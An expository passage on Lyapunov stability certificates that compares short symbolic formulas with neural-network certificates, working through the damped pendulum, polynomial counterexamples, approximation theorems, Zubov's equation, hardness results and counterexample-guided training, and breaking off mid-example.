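# Symbolic and neural Lyapunov certificates: what a person can check in a learned stability guarantee

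## What a Lyapunov function proves, and two ways of writing one

A Lyapunov function is a function of a system's state that never rises as the system moves. An engineer who has one can prove, without solving the equations of motion, that the system settles. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in 1892. LaSalle recalled in *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, a paper for a 1964 symposium, that the method then lay dormant for half a century, until engineers and mathematicians in the Soviet Union took it up after the Second World War. The method's well-known weakness is that nobody has a general recipe for finding the function. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, call the search a long-standing open problem and note that systematic derivations exist only in a few special cases.

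Researchers have recently begun using machine learning for that search. Some programs return a short formula in the state variables, and others return a neural network, specified by its architecture and weights. In either form, the function is a candidate until someone proves that it meets Lyapunov's conditions on a stated region, and then it is a certificate. Advocates of formulas say that people can learn more from them and check them more easily, and that verifying them takes less computation.

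### Systems, equilibria and closed loops

The method applies to a system of ordinary differential equations, written dx/dt = f(x). The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one instant, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and f(x) gives the rate at which each number changes. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system that starts exactly there stays there. The coordinates are usually chosen so that the equilibrium is at the origin. The equilibrium is stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if those paths also converge to it.

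A robot or a power grid also has inputs, such as motor torques, so its equations read dx/dt = f(x, u). A controller is a rule u = k(x) that picks the input from the state. Substituting the rule into the equations gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, k(x)), which has no free input. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) points out that Lyapunov analysis treats a closed loop just like a system that moves on its own. The rule k may be a neural network trained in simulation, in which case physical intuition covers only part of the closed loop and a proof of stability is more valuable.

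### The conditions, and why they work

Call the function V and let D be a region around the equilibrium. Lyapunov's conditions are

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in D;

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x1)·f1(x) + … + (∂V/∂xn)·fn(x) ≤ 0 at every state in D.

The second line is the chain rule. It gives the rate at which V changes along a path, and we can compute that rate from V and f alone, without knowing the path.

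This proves stability because V keeps paths that start near the equilibrium from leaving any small sphere drawn around it inside D. V has a positive minimum m on the sphere. A path that starts inside the sphere with V below m cannot reach the surface, because V would have to rise to m and V never increases along a path. Since V is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, V is below m throughout some smaller ball around it, so every path that starts in that ball stays inside the sphere. If dV/dt is also strictly negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, these paths converge to the equilibrium. V cannot level off at a positive value, because the path would then stay away from the equilibrium, V would keep falling at no less than some fixed rate, and it would eventually drop below zero. So V goes to zero and the path goes to the equilibrium.

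These results are local, meaning they hold for starting states near the equilibrium. A global result covers every starting state, so it requires the conditions to hold everywhere. The usual version also requires V to grow without limit far from the equilibrium, so that no path can go to infinity while V keeps falling. Many real systems have no global result because they have more than one equilibrium or states from which they cannot return to the equilibrium.

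A local result should come with the set of starting states it covers, and it is easy to name the wrong set. If the conditions hold on a box, V does not increase while the state is inside. But a path may still leave the box, and the proof does not apply outside it. A path cannot leave a suitable sublevel set, meaning all the states where V is at most some constant c. LaSalle proves that if this set is bounded and V does not increase in it, no path can leave, because leaving would require V to increase. Once convergence is also established, such a set lies inside the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system returns to the equilibrium.

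Tedrake gives a one-variable example, dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x²/2. Here dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every nonzero x in (−1, 1). The states with V below 1/2 form exactly the interval (−1, 1), which is also the true region of attraction. With two variables, the set found this way usually differs from the true region.

### The damped pendulum

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to propose formulas for V. One of their test systems is a pendulum with friction. With mass, length and gravity all set to 1 and a friction coefficient of 0.1, its equations are

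dx1/dt = x2

dx2/dt = −sin x1 − 0.1·x2

where x1 is the angle and x2 the angular speed. (The paper describes x1 as the angle from the inverted position. The minus sign before the sine means that the origin is in fact the hanging position, and it had better be, since an upright pendulum falls over.) Their program returned

V = 2(1 − cos x1) + x2².

Anyone who has taken a physics course can name the two terms. The first is twice the potential energy, counted from the bottom of the swing, and the second is twice the kinetic energy. V is zero when the pendulum hangs still and positive at every other state with x1 between −π and π. Its slopes are 2 sin x1 in the x1 direction and 2·x2 in the x2 direction, so

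dV/dt = 2 sin x1 · x2 + 2·x2 · (−sin x1 − 0.1·x2) = −0.2·x2².

The two sine terms cancel because gravity only trades one kind of energy for the other. What survives is the loss to friction.

V does not strictly decrease, because the expression −0.2·x2² is zero whenever x2 is zero, at any angle. The proposition that Zou and colleagues state for asymptotic stability requires strict decrease everywhere except at the origin, so their pendulum function does not meet it. The weaker condition, that V never increases, does not prove asymptotic stability. Without friction, the same V still satisfies this condition, with dV/dt equal to zero at every state, but the pendulum swings forever.

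The missing step is LaSalle's invariance principle, which *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability* (LaSalle, 1966) set out for a wide class of systems. If V never increases on a bounded sublevel set, every path in that set approaches the states where dV/dt is zero and would remain zero as the system moves. V may stop decreasing at other states in the set, but only temporarily.

For the pendulum, the marked states are those with zero speed. To stay among them, the pendulum must keep zero speed, so dx2/dt must also be zero, which requires sin x1 to be zero. This is true only when the pendulum hangs straight down or stands straight up. At the end of a swing, the pendulum stops and loses no energy for an instant, but gravity immediately sets it moving again. V equals 4 in the upright position, so a sublevel set around the hanging position with c below 4 excludes the upright position,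 and every path in that set converges to the hanging position.

One can avoid LaSalle's principle by choosing a different V. Add the term 0.1·x2·sin x1 to the energy, and the same calculation gives

dV/dt = −(0.2 − 0.1 cos x1)·x2² − 0.1 sin² x1 − 0.01·x2·sin x1,

which is strictly negative for x1 between −π and π, except at the origin. The new V is still positive there. So this function meets the strict condition and proves convergence by itself. The price is a term that corresponds to no energy, and a dV/dt that takes a few lines of inequalities to sign. A stable system generally has many Lyapunov functions: Alfarano and colleagues give a two-variable system for which any positive combination of the two squares will do. The one that is easiest to prove things with need not be the one that is easiest to understand.

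Now for the set of starting states. Zou and colleagues report the pendulum function as valid over the box where x1 is between −π and π and x2 is between −6 and 6. It is true that V never increases there. But start the pendulum at x1 = 3 with speed 6. It leaves the box almost immediately, goes over the top, and comes to rest only after whole turns, with x1 at some other multiple of 2π. The sublevel sets support a smaller claim. The states around the origin with V below 4 form a lens, with x2 between −2 cos(x1/2) and 2 cos(x1/2). Its area is 16, against roughly 75 for the box, so a little over a fifth of the box comes with a guarantee of return. (The formula repeats every full turn, so "around the origin" matters. LaSalle's version of the result refers to a single connected piece for this reason.)

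Even the lens leaves out some starting states that return to rest. A pendulum that passes the bottom at speed 2.1 has V = 4.41, which puts it outside the lens. On the way to the top it would lose at least 0.8 to friction, leaving at most 3.61, which is less than the 4 it needs to get there. So it turns back and settles. States inside such a sublevel set are certain to return, but states outside it may return too.

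The formula is also useful when a learned controller enters. Let a network k apply a torque to the pendulum, so that k(x) joins the second equation. Then

dV/dt = −0.2·x2² + 2·x2·k(x).

An engineer can read a design rule from this line. V does not rise as long as the torque in the direction of motion never exceeds friction, which here is 0.1 times the speed. Someone still has to analyse the network to determine whether it obeys the rule at every state. Even when V is short, dV/dt can be long if the system contains a large learned part. Zou and colleagues tested only systems whose equations, including the controller, were already known formulas.

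### The same pendulum with a neural V

A neural V for the pendulum takes the same two inputs. Suppose it has two hidden layers of ten units each, the size of one of the networks that Zou and colleagues used for comparison on a six-variable system. The first layer then has 20 weights and 10 offsets, the second has 100 weights and 10 offsets, and the output has 10 weights and 1 offset. That makes 151 parameters. If each unit applies the S-shaped function tanh to a weighted sum, the whole network is

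V(x) = c + Σj aj · tanh( bj + Σi wji · tanh( di + pi·x1 + qi·x2 ) ),

with i and j each running from 1 to 10.

The network is also a closed-form expression, which a person could print on one page with all its numbers and differentiate by the chain rule. The usual contrast between "symbolic" and "neural" certificates is therefore somewhat misleading, since both are formulas. They differ in length and in whether their terms mean anything. Each term in the energy function is a physical quantity, and the sines cancel when the function's slopes are multiplied by the pendulum's equations. The same multiplication generally produces no cancellation for the network, where no single tanh stands for anything in particular.

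Imitating the energy closely is not enough either. Where x2 is zero, dV/dt equals −sin x1 times the slope of V in the x2 direction. For the energy, that slope is zero. For a close imitation, it is a small number whose sign depends on how training ended, and V rises wherever that sign is opposite to that of sin x1. To meet the conditions, the network needs a slope with the same sign as sin x1 on that line, which the added term 0.1·x2·sin x1 provides in the strict formula above. A good neural certificate for the pendulum is therefore unlikely to be just the energy in another form.

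### What "interpretable" could mean for a certificate

People who prefer formulas call them interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that authors were using that word for several different properties, often without saying which. He was writing about models that make predictions from data, but two of his distinctions also apply to Lyapunov functions. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part, including each input and parameter, has an intuitive explanation.

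The pendulum's energy function is both simulatable and decomposable. The strict version, which adds a product of speed and sine, is almost as simulatable but less decomposable. The 151-parameter network is not decomposable in any useful sense, but it is closer to being simulatable than its reputation suggests. One evaluation takes 130 multiplications and 20 values of tanh, which is about an hour of tedious work with a calculator. Lipton warned against judging transparency by the type of model, since a large enough linear model or decision tree could be less transparent than a compact network. Likewise, a symbolic certificate with ten variables and sixty terms would hardly be transparent.

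Later work has used simulatability and decomposability in much this way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes symbolic regression, which fits short formulas to data, as aiming at simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned both notions into survey questions. People chose a formula's output from several options (simulatability) and answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves through an interval (decomposability).

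Neither notion quite fits a certificate, however. Lyapunov's conditions concern every state in a region, so a person could compute the network's V correctly at a thousand states and still miss one where V rises. The energy function is easy to check because its derivative, dV/dt = −0.2·x2², is clearly never positive for any x2. But dV/dt depends on the system as well as on V, so a test of whether people can read V would not show how easy dV/dt is to check.

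### The three claims

Zou and colleagues make a testable case for formulas. Their first claim is that a formula gives insight. They argue that a network is a black box, which limits what anyone can learn from it about the system's behavior, while a symbolic V helps engineers design controllers with guaranteed stability. The torque rule above is a small example. The pendulum shows that the search works, but it is weak evidence of insight, because physicists knew the energy function long before the program found it. Stronger evidence would be a case where the program found a formula from which people learned something new about the system.

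They also make a bolder claim about auditing, that a formula can potentially make formal verification unnecessary because a reader can check the conditions directly. They illustrate it with a three-variable system for which dV/dt is −2·x2² − x3·sin(2·x3). On their region, x3 stays between −1.5 and 1.5, so sin(2·x3) has the same sign as x3 and dV/dt is never positive. Alfarano and colleagues make the related point that a mathematician would find it hard to tell whether a neural V holds globally. But checking the sign is only part of an audit, which is an independent check of what the certificate guarantees, for which starting states and on which assumptions. For the pendulum, the algebra took one line, but the auditor still had to supply LaSalle's principle and replace the box with a sublevel set about a fifth of its size.

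The remaining claim is about computing time. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the conditions over a whole region or find a state where they fail. Zou and colleagues argue that it finishes sooner on a formula than on a neural network, because a formula has fewer parameters, no layers of nonlinear units, and terms that may cancel. This could be true even of formulas that nobody understands. It also depends on the size of the network and the verifier's method, which both affect how long a neural V takes to verify.

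## Theorems on which systems have a short formula and what networks can represent

All three claims about formulas assume that the system has a V with a short formula. Every stable system has some V, but some very simple systems have no polynomial V, and others have only very large ones.

### Existence without a formula

Converse Lyapunov theorems show that a stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function V, the kind of function Lyapunov's theorem uses to prove stability. José Luis Massera proved in 1949 that a continuously differentiable V exists if f is continuously differentiable and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. In 1956 Jaroslav Kurzweil assumed only that f is continuous and still obtained a V with derivatives of every order. So a V exists for such an asymptotically stable system even when a program fails to find one.

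The usual construction shows why these theorems don't produce a formula. Let φ(t, x) be the state at time t on the path that starts at x, and suppose that paths converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast. Then define

V(x) = ∫ |φ(t, x)|² dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

As the state moves along its path, the integral no longer includes the part already covered, so dV/dt = −|x|² and both of Lyapunov's conditions hold. But writing down this V requires φ, the solution that Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) try to find a V without φ, using a language model to propose its terms and an optimizer to fit the coefficients.

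### A two-line system with no polynomial V

Linear systems are the happy exception. If a linear system is asymptotically stable, it has a quadratic V, and solving a set of linear equations produces it. One might hope that stable polynomial systems likewise have polynomial V's, perhaps of higher degree. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo ended that hope in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011), with the system

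dx/dt = −x + xy

dy/dt = −y.

It is globally stable, and V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves it. V is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and grows without limit in every direction. Its slopes are 2x/(1 + x²) and 2y, so

dV/dt = 2x²(y − 1)/(1 + x²) − 2y².

The first term is positive when y is above 1, which looks like trouble. Putting everything over the common denominator settles the matter:

dV/dt = −[x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²]/(1 + x²).

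Every term in the bracket is a square or a product of squares, so dV/dt is negative everywhere except at the origin.

Ahmadi's doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), proves that no polynomial can do the same job. The argument uses the explicit solution,

y(t) = y(0)·e^(−t), x(t) = x(0)·exp( y(0)·(1 − e^(−t)) − t ).

While y is above 1, x moves away from zero, and it moves very far if y starts high. From a start at (10, 10), y falls to 1 after 2.3 units of time, and by then x has reached e⁹, about 8,100. Over that time x² + y² rises from 200 to about 66 million, while the logarithmic V falls from 104.6 to 19.0.

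Polynomials of higher degree also fail on this system. A path that starts at (k, αk), with k above 1 and α positive, reaches the point (e^(α(k−1)), α) at time ln k. For all but finitely many values of α, the polynomial depends on x along the line y = α. With any other α, a polynomial of degree d grows no faster than k^d at the starting points but exponentially in k at the later points, so for large enough k it increases along the path. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, extended the argument to ratios of polynomials, which fail on this system for the same reason.

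The system still has a short formula with two terms. Whether a search finds it depends on whether the search allows logarithms or other functions that grow slowly enough. The transformer that Alfarano and colleagues trained found a non-polynomial V for this system.

### Polynomials on bounded regions

The proof needs starting points arbitrarily far from the origin, and few engineers do. Take V = a·x² + y² with a positive. Then

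dV/dt = −2a·x²·(1 − y) − 2y²,

and a little calculus shows that this is negative at every nonzero state where V is below 6.75, whatever a is. With a = 1, that sublevel set is a disc of radius 2.6. With a = 0.02, it contains the whole box where x lies between −10 and 10 and y between −2 and 2. Shrinking a further makes the ellipse as wide as anyone could want, but it never gets taller than 2.6 in either direction. To go higher, one needs a different V.

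Peet (2007), in *Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions*, proved that polynomials suffice for this more modest aim under two assumptions. First, the system must be exponentially stable on the region, meaning that a path's distance from the equilibrium stays below a fixed multiple of its starting distance times a decaying exponential. Second, f must have n + 2 continuous derivatives, where n is the number of state variables. Polynomial systems and the pendulum meet this smoothness assumption, but a closed loop whose controller is a network of ReLU units does not, because each unit has a kink at zero.

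The example above satisfies both assumptions on every ball around the origin. The explicit solution shows that the fixed multiple can be e^r on a ball of radius r. So there is a polynomial V for each ball, but no single polynomial works on every ball.

Peet's proof starts from the smooth V that a converse theorem supplies and approximates it by a polynomial. The polynomial must match the slopes of V as well as its values, because dV/dt depends on the slopes. The error must also shrink near the equilibrium, because dV/dt shrinks to zero there, roughly in proportion to |x|², and any fixed error would eventually exceed it. Peet therefore takes the second-order Taylor polynomial of V near the origin and corrects it elsewhere, so that the error also shrinks in proportion to |x|².

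This argument gives no limit on the polynomial's degree, but *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (Peet and Papachristodoulou, 2012) does. Its proof replaces the exact path in the integral for V with polynomial approximations, which makes V a polynomial and a sum of squares. The degree of V is below 2q^(Nk−1), where q is the degree of f, N is the number of time intervals and k is the number of approximation steps on each interval. N and k depend on how fast the paths converge, how far they can overshoot and how steeply f varies.

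Their test case was the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, which has a stable equilibrium at the origin. Using rates estimated from simulations, they got a bound of degree 6. The corresponding V has a short formula, proportional to 48|x|² + 12·x·f(x) + |f(x)|². They confirmed that V decreases on a ball of radius 0.25 and found that it does not on a ball of radius 1. The degree bound grows quickly for systems that converge more slowly. A cubic system in two variables with Nk = 5 instead of 2 would have a bound of degree 162, and a general polynomial of that degree has 13,366 terms.

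No bound can depend only on the number of variables and the degree of f. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, constructed cubic systems in two variables whose simplest polynomial V has as high a degree as one likes. The paths spiral inwards, more and more slowly as one parameter approaches zero, and in the limit they become closed loops. If polynomials of some fixed degree always worked, they would converge to a polynomial that stays constant on those loops, and there is no such polynomial. Yet one short formula covers the entire family:

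V = (2x² + y²)^λ·(x² + y²),

where λ is an irrational number that appears in the equations. Over this family, the polynomial's degree measures how badly polynomials suit the problem. It has little to do with how complicated the systems are.

### Systems that defeat polynomials near the equilibrium

Peet's theorem needs exponential stability, and some systems converge more slowly. In *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018), Ahmadi and El Khadir gave a degree-seven system in two variables with no polynomial V on any neighbourhood of the origin. This left open Ahmadi's conjecture that every stable homogeneous polynomial system, in which all terms have the same degree, has a homogeneous polynomial V.

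Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro to discover the counterexample, and published a proof that the Lean proof assistant has checked. The system is

dx/dt = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³

dy/dt = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³.

The system is easier to understand in polar coordinates, where dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ) and dθ/dt = r². The state circles the origin, and twice in each turn its distance from the origin grows about 34-fold. The distance shrinks by more than this in between, so after a full turn it is smaller by a factor of about 535.

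A V for this system has to discount those excursions, so it must be much smaller in some directions than in others. The function

V = (x² + y²)·exp( −10xy/(x² + y²) )

has the right shape. Along paths it satisfies dV/dt = −2(x² + y²)·V, which is plainly negative. At a fixed distance from the origin, its largest value is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times its smallest.

No polynomial of any degree can vary around the circle in the required way. Suppose P is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N that meets the conditions. Let p(θ) be its value on the unit circle, and let g(θ) be the slope of ln p divided by 2N. For P not to increase along paths, w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g must never be negative. The second Fourier coefficient of a function measures how strongly it oscillates twice per turn. For w, this coefficient has size at most 1, because w is never negative and averages 1. For g, its size is below 1,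 which Liu and Fitzsimmons prove by factoring p. The coefficient of w + g therefore has size less than 2. But w + g equals 1 − 5 cos 2θ, whose coefficient has size 5/2, so no such P exists.

They also rule out every V that is real-analytic near the origin, meaning that it equals its Taylor series there. Networks built from tanh units are real-analytic, so none of any size can meet the strict conditions on a full neighbourhood of this equilibrium. Many formula searches would fail for the same reason. Fu and colleagues, for example, build their terms from products, powers, exponentials, sines and cosines, and every such combination is real-analytic. The successful V is not real-analytic at the origin because it contains a division by x² + y².

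With division allowed, homogeneous systems are well behaved. Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that each one that is asymptotically stable has a V equal to a polynomial divided by a power of x1² + … + xn². Liu and Fitzsimmons give a rational V for their own system, and it fits on one line:

V = (x² + y²)·[(x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²)]⁵.

Numerical verifiers usually leave a small ball around the equilibrium unchecked, and the obstacle disappears outside that ball. A tanh network or a polynomial could therefore pass verification on this system, but the verification could not be extended to the ball to prove stability.

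### How long a general polynomial is

A general polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n!·d!) terms. The table compares these counts with the number of parameters in a network with two hidden layers of ten units, the size used earlier for the pendulum.

| State variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 28 | 151 |
| 6 | 28 | 210 | 924 | 191 |
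| 10 | 66 | 1,001 | 8,008 | 231 |

A Lyapunov polynomial has no constant or linear terms, because V is zero and has its minimum at the equilibrium. This removes only 7 of the 210 terms in a general quartic in six variables, and 11 of the 1,001 in ten variables. The six-variable quartic therefore still has more coefficients than the network has parameters, and the ten-variable quartic has over four times as many. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because a network of fixed size may be too small for a ten-variable problem. Even so, a person won't understand the system by reading 990 terms.

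Even a handful of terms can be hard to judge. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a two-variable system that has no polynomial V below degree 8. A sum-of-squares program found this one of degree 8:

V = 0.02x1⁸ + 0.015x1⁷x2 + 1.743x1⁶x2² − 0.106x1⁵x2³ − 3.517x1⁴x2⁴ + 0.106x1³x2⁵ + 1.743x1²x2⁶ − 0.015x1x2⁷ + 0.02x2⁸.

V has only nine terms, but it is not obviously positive. At x1 = x2 = 1 the terms nearly cancel and leave 0.009. Rounding the coefficients to two decimal places would make V exactly zero there, so it would no longer be a Lyapunov function.

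A formula in many variables can be short only if it omits most of the possible terms. Fu and colleagues enforce this by allowing at most ten terms. Some systems have such a V, especially those with a physical energy, but none of the theorems above guarantees one.

### What networks can approximate

Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1990 that a network with a single hidden layer of smooth units can approximate a smooth function and its gradient to any accuracy on any bounded region. The gradient matters here because dV/dt depends on it. If a true V has dV/dt ≤ −m on some part of the region, and the network's gradient differs from that of V by less than m divided by the top speed |f|, then the network's output also decreases along the system's trajectories there.

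Near the equilibrium, the margin m goes to zero and the argument fails, as it did for polynomials. For dx/dt = −x, the function x²/2 has slope x. A network with slope x + 0.01 approximates it closely, but gives dV/dt = −x(x + 0.01), which is positive for x between −0.01 and 0. More training can shrink this interval without removing it. A network therefore needs either a design that forces the right behaviour at the origin or a separate proof near it.

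The approximation theorem also doesn't give the number of units the network needs. For functions in general, the number needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid has the same problem, since ten points per axis make a hundred points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

Lars Grüne found conditions under which Lyapunov functions avoid this growth. Suppose the system consists of small subsystems, each with at most s variables, that influence one another weakly enough to satisfy a small-gain condition. The system then has a V of the form V1(z1) + V2(z2) + …, where each zi is the state of one subsystem, and a separate small network can learn each part. Larger systems need more of these networks, and each must be somewhat more accurate to keep the total error from growing, but for a fixed s the total number of units grows only polynomially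 with the number of variables.

The same structure also shortens formulas. If a ten-variable V splits into five quartics in two variables each, it has at most 60 terms instead of 990. So Grüne's result is not a reason to prefer networks to formulas, since both benefit when the subsystems interact weakly. Without some structure of this kind, neither is guaranteed to stay small. One practical advantage of networks is that the user doesn't have to guess in advance whether V needs a logarithm.

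### Zubov's equation and the size of the region

A V that meets the conditions may still certify only a small part of the region of attraction. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found an equation whose solution describes the whole of it. Choose a function h that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and look for a W with W(0) = 0 and

dW/dt = −h(x)·(1 − W).

Under mild conditions on f and h, the region of attraction is exactly the set where W is below 1. The integral of h along the path that starts at x, written I(x), is finite if the path converges to the equilibrium quickly enough and infinite if it never converges. The function W = 1 − exp(−I) maps these values to the range from 0 to 1, so W equals 1 exactly where the path does not converge. Differentiating W along a path gives Zubov's equation.

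For the one-variable system dx/dt = −x + x³ from the previous section, a reader can check by hand that W = x² satisfies dW/dt = −h(1 − W) with h = 2x². Differentiating W along the system gives dW/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − W). W is below 1 exactly on (−1, 1), which is the true region of attraction.

Such simple solutions are rare, because computing I(x) again requires the paths. Researchers therefore approximate W. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025), Serry, Li and colleagues derived a version of the equation for systems that move in steps and must respect limits on the state. They multiply each step's contribution by a factor that becomes infinite when the state breaks a limit, so W is below 1 only for starting states that return safely. They then train a network to satisfy the equation. Because the network only approximates W, a network value below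 1 doesn't guarantee that a starting state returns safely. To get a guarantee, they have to start from a small ellipse that a quadratic function certifies and use a verifier to extend the certified region outwards.

A better V can certify a larger region, but how much larger depends on the system. For the damped pendulum, the energy function certified a lens of area 16. The quadratic V = x1² + 0.1·x1·x2 + x2² decreases on the sublevel set V ≤ 0.95, an ellipse of area 3. Tuning the coefficients can roughly double that area, which is still much smaller than the lens. Peet and Papachristodoulou made a similar comparison for the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, whose true region of attraction is the inside of a closed curve. They searched for sum-of-squares V's of degree 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the certified region expanded towards the curve as the degree rose.

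Serry and colleagues judge that, before networks were trained on Zubov's equation, learned estimates of the region of attraction did not significantly outperform those from quadratics and sum-of-squares polynomials. A network's flexibility alone doesn't produce a large region, because a V that certifies only a small region also satisfies Lyapunov's conditions. Zubov's equation gives the training a target that extends to the true boundary of the region of attraction. A formula that extended as far would have to describe that boundary, which has no simple equation for most systems.

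### Hardness and undecidability

Checking a formula can be very hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a quartic polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve many well-known combinatorial problems that computer scientists believe have no fast method.

Ahmadi and Parrilo prove a closely related result by turning a logic puzzle into a polynomial. The puzzle has many yes/no variables and many clauses, each requiring that exactly one of three statements be true. For the single clause "exactly one of a, b and c", the polynomial is

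p = a²(1 − a)² + b²(1 − b)² + c²(1 − c)² + (a + b + c − 1)².

The first three terms vanish only if each variable is 0 or 1, and the last only if exactly one of them is 1. More clauses add more squares. Clearly p is never negative, but Lyapunov's condition requires V to be strictly positive away from the equilibrium. Checking whether p reaches zero means solving the puzzle, which can be intractable even though every term in the formula has a clear meaning.

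With one extra variable, p becomes a homogeneous quartic V whose zeros away from the origin, if any, correspond to solutions of the puzzle. Ahmadi and Parrilo then consider the system that follows the steepest descent of V. This system is asymptotically stable exactly when V is positive away from the origin, so deciding the stability of cubic systems is NP-hard too. Even for dx/dt = −x, whose paths run straight to the origin, it is NP-hard to decide whether a path can leave the set where a given quartic p is at most 1.

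A formula with sines can express whether a polynomial equation has a solution in integers, because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer. No algorithm can answer that question in every case. Ahmadi and Parrilo report a corresponding result by Newton da Costa and Francisco Doria that no algorithm can decide in general whether the origin is stable if f may contain sines, exponentials and similar functions. The question is still open for polynomial systems. Vladimir Arnold posed it in the 1970s and conjectured that no algorithm exists. A theorem guaranteeing a polynomial V with a computable limit on its degree would have proved Arnold wrong, because a program could then test each degree up to the limit. The counterexamples rule out such a theorem, though a similar one for rational V's remains possible for homogeneous systems.

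These results are less of an obstacle to checking a particular system than they may seem. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as the number of variables increases. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that a proof of it often doesn't give even one explicit hard example or show that hard cases occur at reasonable sizes. The hard systems are also unusual because they have no linear part at the equilibrium. In most engineered systems, the linear part determines local stability, and a computer can check it quickly. The integer trick works only when x is unbounded, because sin(πx) has only finitely many zeros on a bounded box. A system with sines can still be easy to check, as the pendulum's one-line check shows.

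The theorems therefore don't show that ordinary systems are hard, or how many of them have a V of ten terms or fewer. Evidence on that number has to come from running searches on large collections of systems and counting the successes.

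## How certificates are found, and how often each search succeeds

Finding a Lyapunov function V requires choosing its form and the numbers in it. Neural methods and sum-of-squares programs start with a fixed form and search only for the numbers. Formula searches have to find both, and several of them fail because they find the right terms but the wrong coefficients.

### Training a network against counterexamples

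A network starts with random weights, so its training needs a number that measures how badly V breaks Lyapunov's conditions. In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao used the average violation over a set of sampled states s1, …, sN. In the form that Zou and colleagues give, this loss is

L = (1/N) · Σi [ max(0, dV/dt at si) + max(0, −V(si)) ].

Each term is zero where V meets the condition and grows with the size of the violation. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce L. A V that is zero everywhere achieves the lowest possible L, so programs need an extra requirement to rule it out. Fu and colleagues require a margin: V must be at least 0.01·|x|² and dV/dt at most −0.01·|x|². Zou and colleagues, who apply the same loss to formulas, give no credit to a formula that leaves out a state variable.

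A loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. A verifier therefore searches the whole region, usually with an SMT solver, which splits the region into boxes and bounds V and dV/dt on each. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, the program adds that state to the sample and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves the conditions or time runs out.

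Chang and colleagues trained a linear controller together with V in such a loop. Alessandro Abate, Andrea Peruffo and others developed a similar method in 2020, and the tool FOSSIL 2.0 (2024) makes it available for general use. Another tool, ANLC (Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control), first checks a grid of states so that it calls the slow solver less often.

The pendulum example shows how the loop works with one unknown number, c. Let V = x1² + c·x1·x2 + x2² near the hanging position, and suppose the program starts at c = 0. The verifier can return the state (0.5, 0.1), where V rises. At that state dV/dt is 0.0021 − 0.235c, so c must exceed 0.009. Suppose the program then tries c = 0.5. V rises at (0, 0.5), where dV/dt is 0.25·(c − 0.2), so c must be below 0.2. The program next tries 0.1, near the middle of the remaining range. This gives the quadratic V from the previous section, which passes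 the verifier's check on the ellipse V ≤ 0.95.

Each counterexample permanently removed part of the range, because dV/dt is linear in c. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to a class of discrete-time systems that switch between modes. Their program always picks a central point among the coefficients still allowed. They proved that it finishes in finitely many steps if the valid coefficients fill a region with nonzero volume. This guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, because a network's output is not linear in its weights, so a counterexample doesn't separate the excluded weights from the remaining ones as simply.

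### Sums of squares as a convex problem

A sum-of-squares (SOS) search looks for a polynomial V of a chosen degree and proves Lyapunov's conditions at the same time. It replaces each condition with a stronger one. V minus a small multiple of |x|² must be a sum of squared polynomials, and so must −dV/dt. A sum of squares is never negative, so the original conditions follow. Some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid V.

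The stronger conditions are easier to search over. A polynomial can be written as zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials such as x1, x2 and x2², and Q is a symmetric matrix of numbers. If z contains enough monomials, the polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀQw ≥ 0 for every list of numbers w. Linear equations connect the entries of Q to the coefficients of V. The search is then a semidefinite program, a convex problem, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

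Mitrai and Tang (2026), in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, test a different method on a system that also illustrates this one:

dx1/dt = −x1 + 4x2

dx2/dt = −x1 − x2³.

Try V = a·x1² + c·x2². Then

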